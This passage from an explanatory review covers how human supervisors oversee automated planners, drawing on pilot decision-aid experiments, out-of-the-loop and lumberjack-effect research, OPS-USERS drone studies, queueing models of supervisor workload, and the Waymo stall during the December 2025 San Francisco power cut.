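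This doesn't rule out critiquing. Pilots had to enter their plans step by step through a keyboard interface that they found cumbersome and sometimes confusing, which probably accounts for part of the extra work. The aid also showed the consequences of a plan without suggesting improvements, which a good critic could do. Still, 15 minutes is a long time in a real emergency, so a system that requires people to plan first has to make planning easy. The ready-made plans weren't a clear success either, since pilots who had them landed no sooner than pilots with charts.

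The same pilots then flew a seventh emergency, in which the damaged aircraft had trouble turning left but the aid's model had the problem reversed. Of the four pilots who appeared to follow the path on the aid's display, three overshot the radio beam that marks the line to the runway, compared with two of the other eight. Following the faulty path and overshooting added about three minutes to the flight. With so few pilots, this is only weak evidence. The same danger applies when software checks a pilot's own plan, because a wrong model of the aircraft can lead it to approve a bad plan as well as produce one.

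Layton and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the computer would show the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot would choose. In the Texas case, pilots would have seen the western and eastern routes together from the start. Comparing them might also have led pilots to ask which would be safer if the forecast was wrong. The researchers warned that pilots could fixate on the options shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the options was poor. They also suggested a warning for routes that pass too close to a developing storm, or a rule against displaying such routes. Designers could add either safeguard only if they already knew about the weakness.

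### Explaining the recommendation

Another idea is to keep the recommendation but explain it, so that people can judge when to reject it. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested this with 12 airline pilots acting as emergency planners on the ground. In each of six scenarios, the pilots had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure, using a NASA program that recommended an airport and runway.

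Sometimes the program gave only the recommendation and basic facts about it. At other times, it added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55 percent, either alone or with the reasons for it. The pilots trusted the program most when it gave reasons and least when it gave neither the probability nor the reasons.

Pilots also looked up the weather or approach charts behind the recommendation less often when it came with a probability. They did so 28 to 44 percent of the time, with or without reasons, compared with 62 to 65 percent when there was no probability. But explanations did not reliably change how often pilots accepted the recommendation, which ranged from 73 to 95 percent across conditions.

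Whether less checking is good depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad and a check always reveals the problem. If pilots check 64 percent of recommendations, about seven bad ones get through. If they check 36 percent, about 13 get through, but the pilots save 280 checks, which could matter a lot when six aircraft need somewhere to land. The experiment can't show which is better because the program always recommended the best option it could find, so the experiment didn't test what pilots do when an explained recommendation is wrong.

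When aircraft had a good chance of landing, showing pilots the probability cut the share of cases in which they explored other airports from 74 percent to 37 or 38 percent. When the chance was poor, they still explored other airports about three-quarters of the time. This is a sensible way to divide their attention if the probabilities are right, but a brittle planner could get those wrong too. A program that treated forecasts as certain would give the route between the Texas storms a high chance of success, and so discourage pilots from checking where they most needed to.

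An explanation could help if it exposed the faulty assumption. A pilot who read "This route assumes that the gap between the storms stays open" would know what to question. But designers have to recognize the assumption as a possible problem before they can write that sentence. In Sadler and colleagues' study, adding reasons to the probability had little further effect on how much pilots checked.

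### Helping before there is a decision to make

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by giving pilots information throughout the flight instead of a recommendation at the end. They divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight. The first group got a table of nearby airports, with their weather, runways and distances, only once an emergency began. The second got the same table with up to three recommended airports. The third got no recommendations, but could also use the table during normal flight, with yellow and red highlights marking possible problems at each airport. The fourth had everything the third had, plus recommendations in an emergency.

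In the most revealing scenario, the pilots were about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Its scoring left out air traffic, although many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. In the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

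| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the group that saw recommendations alone did reliably worse than the group that saw the plain table (p = 0.02). The two pilots in the recommendations-only group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and looked for options themselves. This supports the idea that a suggestion can keep people from using knowledge they have. Pilots in a focus group had raised traffic, the missing variable, without prompting.

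The case for continuous support is weaker. Four of eight pilots is fewer than six, but a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about 30 percent of the time. Even without a recommendation, the highlights may also have misled some pilots. Berlin was a good alternative, but the software marked its slightly wet runway in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway or didn't mention it, while many who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they knew the runway was safe.

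Recommendations didn't always change the outcome. When a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, the software recommended Casablanca, which the researchers had expected pilots to resist. Thirty-one of the 32 pilots chose it because it was the closest, including seven of the eight who had only the table.

Recommendations alone also did not save time compared with continuous support. In the heart attack scenario, pilots who had continuous support as well as recommendations decided an average of 82 seconds sooner than those who had only recommendations, although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca as the place to go in an urgent case, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without such a plan had to start by checking the recommendation.

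One pilot compared this with good practice in a two-person cockpit, where it is better for the captain to let the first officer speak first. A captain who names a preferred airport and then asks for objections will probably hear none. Several participants suggested that the software should likewise wait until the pilots had made their own decision.

Preparing in advance was less useful when events interrupted it or took an unexpected form. After an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine while the aircraft kept moving, and then had to work out again which airports were near. When Hamburg closed, the pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they had plenty of time and needed an airport that suited the passengers and the airline. Many of the pilots who had recommendations went back to using them as a starting point. This seriously limits preparation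 as a remedy for brittleness, because pilots may well be unprepared for the same situations that the designers did not foresee.

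## Does changing plans keep supervisors aware of the situation?

Supervisors who regularly work on the plan might understand the whole situation better than those who only watch, and so be readier to step in when the planner fails, even in ways they have never rehearsed. Laboratory experiments give this idea some support. But the main experiment on changing a planner's weights measured awareness without making the planner fail. Researchers also still disagree about whether automation makes experienced operators less aware.

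### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person is "out of the loop" when automation does so much of a task that the person no longer follows what is going on. In slides on the problem, Endsley writes that it then becomes harder to detect that the system has failed and to understand what state it is in. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, without realizing which of the two the autopilot was following.

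In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a car navigation task and an expert system to help with it. Some participants made every decision themselves. For the others, depending on their group, the system recommended an option, acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided everything alone. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to continue without it.

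People who had relied on more automation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They could still report the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including complacency and changes in the feedback people get from the system, and concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a computer choose a route can see the same information as someone choosing it themselves, without comparing the options or working out why one is better.

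The experiment supports giving people some control over decisions, but none of its participants edited a plan. Approving a recommendation and changing a planner's weights both involve people in the decision, but may not have the same effect.

Supervisors may stay more aware of the situation if they keep even one step of a task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they worked this way than under full automation. This suggests that they were paying more attention, though not necessarily that they understood more.

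### Adjustable weights and awareness

Clare and colleagues tested whether changing a planner's weights has a similar benefit. They recruited 30 students and researchers, with an average age of 21, and divided them into three groups of ten. One group used OPS-USERS with fixed weights, another could select one of five goals at a time, and the third could select any combination of the five. Each participant had a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice, then ran two 20-minute missions.

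In one mission, participants had the same orders throughout, which were to track every target they found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, they received new orders every five minutes. They began by searching as much area as possible and had to leave hostile targets alone for the first ten minutes. By the last five minutes, destroying those targets was their top priority.

The researchers measured awareness by asking participants questions about the mission through a chat window and by sending them intelligence about four targets they could not identify at first. Participants had to match each report to a target on the map and relabel that target as hostile or friendly. The table gives the group averages from Clare's thesis on the same experiment.

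| Measure | Fixed weights | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, stable orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Questions answered correctly, stable orders | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Questions answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly, stable orders | 40% | 63% | 65% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly, changing orders | 47% | 77% | 90% |

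The groups did not differ reliably in the number of targets they found, the area they searched, the time they spent tracking targets or the number of hostile targets they destroyed. They found almost the same number of targets in the mission where the orders changed, and the largest gap appeared when the orders stayed the same. If adjustable weights protect a planner against outdated priorities, they should have helped most when the orders changed.

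Participants seemed more aware of the situation when they could adjust the weights. Those who could select any combination of goals relabelled unknown targets more accurately than those with fixed weights (p = 0.003), as did those who could select one goal (p = 0.019). The any-combination group also answered more questions correctly than the fixed-weight group (p = 0.013), while its advantage over the single-goal group was marginal (p = 0.057). The last two values come from Clare's thesis. The later article swaps them, but the averages and the article's discussion fit the thesis version.

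### How strong is the awareness result?

The differences are based on very few answers. The reported averages and their spread imply two questions per mission, so each group of ten answered 40 in total. The any-combination group got 38 right and the fixed-weight group got 30 right. The statistical tests also treated the 60 missions as if 60 different people had run them, which tends to make p-values too small.

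Clare also points out that he ran about 36 tests, so about two would be expected to look significant by chance even if the interfaces made no difference. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0014, and none of the awareness results meets that threshold. The threshold is strict, and the any-combination group scored highest on both awareness measures in both missions, so the effect could well be real. But we can't be confident about its size.

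An interface fault may also have exaggerated the relabelling result. When attacks were forbidden, participants with selectable goals could stop the planner from scheduling them, but those with fixed weights could not. The fixed-weight group kept getting requests to approve attacks, and the button for refusing also changed the target's label from "hostile" back to "unknown". All ten people in this group pressed it at least once, and many never restored the label. Clare therefore left this group out when he compared how many hostile targets people destroyed in that mission, but he kept its relabelling scores. If the cancelled labels counted as errors, the fault caused part of the 43-point gap between the fixed-weight and any-combination groups.

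The gap was still 25 points in the mission with stable orders. That mission gives a cleaner comparison because participants could attack at any time and had little reason to press the button.

The reason for the gap is less clear. Clare and colleagues suggest that people who can change the goals have to keep track of them, which engages them more in the mission. But participants with selectable goals may simply have had more time to read their messages. Even people with fixed weights had all the supervisor's other tasks to do, so no group was truly out of the loop, and the experiment compared high involvement with slightly higher involvement.

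Reminders might also help people stay aware. Across all three groups, participants relabelled targets more accurately (p = 0.013) and found more targets when new orders kept arriving. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the orders gave better guidance or reminded people of their goals. The two missions also had different target layouts, so one may have been easier. But if a message every five minutes works as well as adjustable weights, it would be a much simpler way to keep supervisors informed.

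### Fiddling with goals and breaking the rules

Being able to select only one goal at a time led people to switch often. The single-goal group changed the weights an average of 28.3 times per mission, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for the any-combination group. They changed the weights on about two-thirds of their visits to the schedule display, compared with about one-third for the other group. A person who wants the vehicles both to track targets and to save fuel has to keep alternating between the two goals if the program allows only one at a time.

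This restriction had a clear advantage when the orders contained only one goal. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding new targets was the top priority, the single-goal group found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.8 and 5.9 for the other groups.

But three people in the single-goal group, and nobody in the other groups, destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it. If the interface made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of all three violations falling in this group. The result is suggestive, but three people are too few to prove much. Clare and colleagues think the extra switching probably increased the chance of error, but also mention inexperience, poor training and poor design as possible causes.

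The violations are troubling because these three participants must have both selected the attack goal and approved a launch. They had apparently lost track of what they were allowed to do, even though they were constantly changing the plan. The fixed-weight group had the lowest relabelling scores, but its participants remembered the mission's most important rule and refused all of the repeated requests for forbidden attacks.

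Control also affected people's confidence. With stable orders, the any-combination group rated its own performance at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the fixed-weight group. Unlike the awareness results, this difference remains significant after correction for multiple tests. Since the groups' mission results did not reliably differ, participants' confidence is poor evidence that they performed well. A supervisor who feels in control might be slower to suspect a problem, although the experiment did not test this.

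A supervisor can know where every target is and still have little idea what the planner will do next. Being able to change the weights did not always make the planner easier to understand. One participant who could select any combination of goals wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me in the decision making." Three of the 20 people with selectable goals also thought the planner favoured some goals over others, although the researchers had told them that all selected goals counted equally.

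### Did participants just choose better weights?

Clare and colleagues leave open whether participants merely set the weights better than the programmers had, or whether their changes took the system beyond what it could have achieved alone. The five selectable goals closely matched the measures the researchers used to judge the missions, so participants had the controls they needed to score well.

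A fair test would include a planner that changes its own weights whenever new orders arrive. If the orders are to search as much area as possible, for example, a simple program could select area coverage as easily as a person could. Such a program might have reproduced much of the single-goal group's early lead in finding targets. If it did as well as the participants over the whole mission, the case for letting people change the weights would depend on whether doing so keeps them aware of the situation.

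The awareness benefit needs a separate test, because people might learn more from seeing the effects of a weight change than from making it. When participants select a new goal, they see a different schedule, which hints at how the planner works. Researchers could pair each supervisor with an observer who sees the same orders, weight changes and schedules but can't change anything. If both were equally aware, a better display would give the same benefit with fewer opportunities for mistakes.

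However, better displays don't always work. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that more transparency helped people when the automation controlled individual components of a system, but they could not repeat this result with automation that carried out whole procedures. A planner that coordinates four vehicles seems closer to the second kind, so showing supervisors more of its workings may not be enough.

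### The lumberjack effect

The wider dispute is about what people lose as automation takes over more of their work. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors*. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, which is higher when a computer chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information, or when people have less say at any of these stages. They then measured how outcomes changed with the degree of automation, using a correlation from −1 to +1.

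| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improves ordinary work but leaves people worse at taking over when the automation fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

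The evidence on routine performance is fairly strong, but the evidence on awareness is mixed. Awareness fell as automation increased in five of the 11 experiments, showed no relationship with it in four and rose in two. One of the two was Endsley's own experiment with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The average decline was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. Testing for a change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.1.

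Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper trade-off when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the experiments that made this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This would be very relevant to planners, which recommend actions. Letting supervisors revise the recommendation might restore some of the thinking that the planner had taken over. But judging by the published correlations for individual experiments, the −0.90 figure comes from only two, both run by overlapping teams in Berlin.

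The meta-analysis also doesn't compare supervisors who can change a plan with supervisors who can't. It supports keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over later, but it doesn't show whether occasional edits are enough. Someone who clicks "accept" 50 times in a row can change the plan but may not be thinking about it any more than someone who can't.

### Do experienced operators lose awareness too?

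Most of the 18 experiments used students and fairly simple tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the results apply to places like nuclear control rooms, where trained crews work together on complicated systems. In a reply to one critic, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't just scale up predictions from one to the other. Their doubts grew out of a series of simulator studies that began in the late 1990s, some of which appear in their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

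*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the crews carry out procedures, with one manual version and three increasing degrees of automation. The crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation, but the study did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance during failures.

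This appears to contradict the lumberjack effect directly, but *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply by defenders of the effect including Wickens and Onnasch, disputes that it was a proper test. Its most important objection is that the automation did not fail. In the simulator, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system would not close, while the computer system that guided the crews kept working. Automation that helps people deal with faults could easily make them better at handling a stuck valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when that help disappears or gives wrong advice.

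The same distinction applies to planners. If an engine fails and the planner correctly proposes a landing site, more automation may be what the crew needs, but if the planner proposes flying between two storms that are about to merge, the crew has to notice that the plan is wrong. The second case is an example of brittleness, and we can learn little about it from an experiment in which only the engine fails.

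Wickens and colleagues also question how the study measured awareness. Crews judged how important various plant measurements were at a given moment, but did not have to report the current values. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. The operators' own ratings of whether automation left them out of the loop followed the pattern the lumberjack effect predicts.

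These objections weaken the nuclear study as a refutation, but they aren't evidence that experienced crews lose awareness. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and did not soften their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that few studies had tested real operators in complex settings and that the question remains open.

Other realistic studies haven't settled the question. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested expert operators in a complex simulation with three levels of automation and said that their results confirmed some laboratory findings. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation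 was on, but others did not.

Accident records show that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. Of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation that Valerie Gawron listed in 2019, 58 percent involved people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. That figure doesn't measure how often automation causes such problems, because the list leaves out flights on which a crew lost track of the situation and recovered, and flights on which automation kept the crew better informed.

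In later work on what researchers should count as an automation failure, Jamieson and Skraaning (2024) used several airline accidents to argue that real failures are more complex than the sudden breakdowns common in experiments. A planner may keep producing plausible plans long after its assumptions stop being true, so a supervisor gets no clear signal to take over. To test whether changing plans helps supervisors notice such failures, researchers would need to let only some of them make changes, introduce a hidden fault in the planner, and measure how long each group takes to notice it.

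## How much of the supervisor's time and attention does it take?

Finding faults in plans takes time that a supervisor also needs for other tasks. In experiments with OPS-USERS, more frequent prompts to consider a new plan raised operators' workload and lowered the whole system's performance. The problem can be much worse for someone who oversees many machines, because an event that disrupts one may disrupt all of them at once.

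### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied the workload of the 31 operators whose search results were compared earlier with those of an obedient operator. Prompts to look at a new schedule came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 times in a ten-minute mission.

If an operator spends 15 seconds looking at each new schedule, prompts every 120 seconds would take up 12.5 percent of the operator's time, which must also cover other duties. Prompts every 45 seconds would take up 33 percent, and prompts every 30 seconds would take up 50 percent.

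In the experiment, faster prompting increased workload and made performance worse. Every operator worked at all three rates, so differences between people can't explain this. But overload probably isn't the whole explanation, because faster prompting also reduced the area searched under the obedient operator, who was hardly overloaded.

Besides the nine operators who followed the prompts, at least a third of the group ignored them, and the rest fell in between. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that operators who cooperated with the planner performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored it.

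Answering prompts takes work, but Cummings and colleagues found that ignoring them and forcing rapid replans took more. If each look takes 15 seconds, an operator who follows prompts every 45 seconds spends a third of the mission on schedules, while one who ignores them and opens the display every 25 seconds spends 60 percent.

However, the operators chose how to respond to prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that following them improves performance. An operator already struggling might ignore prompts for lack of time. Operators with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft also tended to perform poorly, while those who played video games tended to cooperate more with the planner and perform better.

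### Letting operators choose the rate

One response is to let people decide how often the planner prompts them. Clare and colleagues added a dial to OPS-USERS that let operators set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. They had 29 people run three 15-minute missions each. The dial started at 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

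Operators changed the interval between replanning prompts in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value strongly influenced the intervals they used. The average interval per mission was 65 seconds when it started at 30, 70 seconds when it started at 45, and 102 seconds when it started at 120. The medians were 30, 45 and 93 seconds, so many operators who started at 30 or 45 seconds kept that interval. Those who started at 120 seconds were the most likely to change it, and the researchers note that operators in the earlier experiment generally couldn't wait that long between replans.

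Missions that started with faster prompts again produced worse results, even though operators could slow the prompts down and kept their workload manageable. Designers who let operators adjust the prompt rate therefore still have to choose the starting rate carefully.

How often the system should prompt the operator to replan also depends on the job. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, a report on the same study, found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. An operator ordered to attack targets might reasonably want more prompts than one ordered to watch them.

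### The 70 percent threshold

Clare and colleagues measured utilization by counting operators as busy when they were creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, exchanging messages or working on the schedule. Watching the map didn't count, so an operator with a utilization of 60 percent may spend much of the other 40 percent thinking about where a lost target has gone.

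Researchers often treat 70 percent as the point above which performance tends to suffer. Clare's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, cites Schmidt (1978), Rouse (1983), Cummings and Guerlain (2007) and Nehme (2009) for this figure.

The figure is a rule of thumb, and an average can hide short periods of heavy workload. A supervisor who is busy 95 percent of the time for five minutes and 35 percent for the next 15 has an average utilization of only 50 percent, but will have very little attention to give a planner that fails in the first five minutes.

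Too little work can also be a problem. Clare's thesis refers to the Yerkes-Dodson law, under which performance rises with workload and then falls. But the thesis covers only moderate and high workloads and leaves boredom and fatigue to other researchers.

### Why waits grow so quickly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, suggests another reason to keep utilization well below 100 percent. Suppose each vehicle asks the supervisor for a decision every 120 seconds on average, and each decision takes an average of 20 seconds. One vehicle takes up 20/120 of the supervisor's time, or about 17 percent, so six vehicles would take up all of it. In the simplest queueing model, if u is the utilization, written as a fraction, then

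average wait before the supervisor starts on a request = 20 × u / (1 − u) seconds

| Vehicles | Utilization | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 33% | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The fifth vehicle adds no more work than the fourth did, but it makes the average wait two and a half times as long. The supervisor in this model never gets tired or confused, so results can deteriorate at around 70 percent utilization even when the supervisor is working as well as ever.

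Small changes in how long a decision takes also have large effects on the average wait. With five vehicles, spending two extra seconds checking each request raises the average wait from 100 seconds to about 240. Cutting each decision to 15 seconds would reduce it to 25 seconds. A busy supervisor therefore has a strong reason to accept the computer's suggestion without checking it.

The model makes several assumptions:

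- Requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate.
- The time per decision varies randomly around the average, with many short decisions and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One supervisor handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival, and always works at the same speed.
- No request expires or becomes more urgent while it waits.

With only four or five vehicles, the steady rate is unrealistic, because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer doesn't usually send another request. If each vehicle works for an average of 120 seconds between getting an answer and sending its next request, the average wait is only about 11 seconds with four vehicles and 16 with five. The simple model suits a supervisor with 40 vehicles better, if each sends a request once every 20 minutes. Together they send as many requests as four vehicles that each send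 one every two minutes, but one waiting vehicle hardly changes the total rate.

Randomness in when requests arrive and how long decisions take matters even more. If four vehicles took turns, with one request arriving exactly every 30 seconds and each decision taking 20 seconds, no vehicle would ever wait. Vehicles wait only when requests bunch together or decisions run long.

### Spreading the work out

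Moving decisions out of the busiest periods would therefore help. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested software meant to make this easier. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on missions to destroy air defences. The aircraft had to reach their targets within set time windows, and operators could ask a command centre to move a window. A request made at least 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the last moment always failed.

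One version of the software predicted when several aircraft would need attention at once, highlighted these bottlenecks on a timeline and recommended moving a particular target's window. Each recommendation addressed only one conflict, so following it could create another later. This version was meant to reduce the demands on operators' attention, but they became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule, which Cummings and Mitchell considered inappropriate.

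Another version gave the operator up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected. This relieved the operator of several tasks, but people who used it showed signs of automation bias. Cummings and Mitchell also found that overloaded operators coped in two very different ways, with varying success. The study had only 12 participants, so its findings are more useful as warnings to designers than as estimates of how common the problems are.

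### A model of trust and workload

Clare's thesis brings workload and trust together in a computer simulation of an OPS-USERS mission. The model divides the map into 4,150 cells and calculates how quickly the vehicles search new ones:

new cells per second = (automation's speed + operator's contribution) × share of cells not yet searched

An obedient operator, like the one in the earlier comparison, covered 56.2 percent of the map in a 20-minute mission. From this run, Clare estimated the automation's speed at 2.9 cells per second. Using 60 missions from the experiment with adjustable weights, he estimated that the average operator added 0.7 cells per second. Operators added 2.0 cells per second in the 11 missions with the best coverage, but slowed the search by 0.5 cells per second in the 26 with the worst.

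Three feedback loops determine what the simulated operator does. In the first, the operator compares how the search is going with how it ought to be going, and loses trust in the planner if the search falls short. An operator with less trust creates more search tasks and replans more often, which usually speeds up the search and restores some of the trust. These reactions are delayed because people need time to notice a change and longer to revise their opinion of the planner.

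The second loop adjusts the operator's expectations. An operator who watches a slow search for ten minutes may come to regard it as normal and stop intervening, even though the search has not improved.

The third loop represents overload. Each intervention takes time, so more interventions raise the operator's utilization, and when utilization gets too high, the interventions become less effective. In this model, an operator who trusts the planner too much doesn't intervene enough, and one who distrusts it may take on more than they can handle.

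Clare compared the simulation with what operators did. The table shows R², which is 1 when the simulated and real values rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure over time | All missions | Worst coverage | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Utilization | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Search tasks created | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Replans | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

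The model matches the area searched very closely, but this is weak evidence for its theory of trust, because any search covers ground quickly at first and then slows as less remains to be found. With the operator's contribution set to zero, the model matched the obedient operator's mission just as well, with an R² of 0.99. The model uses its trust loop to explain when people intervene, but it predicted this poorly.

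The data also provided little test of the overload loop. Average utilization fell from about 60 percent at the start of the missions to about 30 percent at the end, so it never reached the 70 percent threshold. Clare later applied the model to a harder experiment, with twice as many targets and vehicles that moved five times as fast. The model matched the area searched with an R² above 0.93, but he had to supply the replanning rate instead of having the model predict it.

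A new experiment was a better test of the model because the predictions came before the results. Frequent video-game players tended to trust the planner too much, and those primed to trust it less performed 10 percent better than those primed to trust it more. Clare reports that the model predicted the effect of priming accurately. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that gamers cooperated more and did better, because a person can look at every new schedule without believing that every schedule is good.

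The 60 missions also suggest that operators can intervene often without being overloaded. Operators with the best coverage replanned more often and created more search tasks than those with the worst coverage, but they spent less time on each replan, and their utilization was not reliably higher.

### One person and many cars

Companies that operate driverless cars have a financial reason to assign more vehicles to each supervisor. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) analysed the supervision of cars joining a highway as a queueing problem. In their proposed system, a remote supervisor takes control only when the merging car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a window of 5 to 8 seconds. They based this window on how long people in an earlier study needed to take over a vehicle safely.

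The number of cars one person can supervise depends heavily on how the cars behave. If autonomous cars share their planned movements and make room for each other, fewer merges need a supervisor. According to Hickert and colleagues' analysis, this cooperation improves the reliability of supervision by orders of magnitude, and fewer supervisors are needed per car as more of the traffic becomes autonomous. They conclude that preventing the need for supervision is more effective than adding supervisors.

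Supervisors can also share their work. In the simple queueing model, when one person supervises four vehicles, requests wait an average of 40 seconds. If two people share the requests from eight vehicles, the average wait drops to 16 seconds, because one of them is often free when the other is busy. With 25 people and 1,000 cars that each send a request once every 20 minutes, the average wait is well under a second. In all three cases, each person is busy 67 percent of the time.

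Large fleets are as easy to supervise as these figures suggest only if the cars need help at different times. This is mostly true of merging, since cars reach their ramps at different moments, but a failure that affects a whole city makes many cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

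The cars' designers had planned for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops but occasionally ask for a "confirmation check" before going ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

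Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were, how long they waited or how many people were available to answer them. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) repeated the company's explanation and reported that the frozen taxis had caused traffic jams. The evidence that requests piled up therefore comes mainly from Waymo, though the company had little to gain by inventing a backlog.

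In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, had speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the remote staff's recommendations, or that requests might have exceeded what the staff could handle. Waymo's account supports the last explanation. Smith also warned that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

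This could happen because some of the taxis were blocking others, as pictures from that day show. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. The cleared car may then need help again, and more cars may arrive behind it. Staff would need to know which car was blocking the others and deal with that one first.

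As the outage continued, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was rolling out an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

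The company said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. So the designers had modelled a single dark junction, but not thousands at once. The arrangement worked well until demand exceeded some limit and then got much worse, which is close to Woods's description of brittleness. The limit was in the supply of human help as well as in the software.

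### When every machine asks at once

Supervisors are supposed to make up for brittle planners, but unexpected conditions can affect many machines at once. Demand for human help then peaks when the planners perform worst, so an average taken over ordinary days will badly underestimate how many supervisors are needed at those times.

If a power cut made every car in the same fleet of 1,000 ask for help at once, each of the 25 supervisors would have 40 requests to answer. At 20 seconds per request, the average wait would rise from less than a second on an ordinary day to six and a half minutes, and the last cars would wait 13 minutes. Sharing the work wouldn't help, because every supervisor would be busy.

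The company would need 334 supervisors to answer every car within a minute. On ordinary days they would be busy only 5 percent of the time, so the company would pay for a lot of idle time, and the supervisors might struggle to stay alert. Supervisors with other duties could perhaps be on call, but they would need time to understand the situation before they could answer safely.

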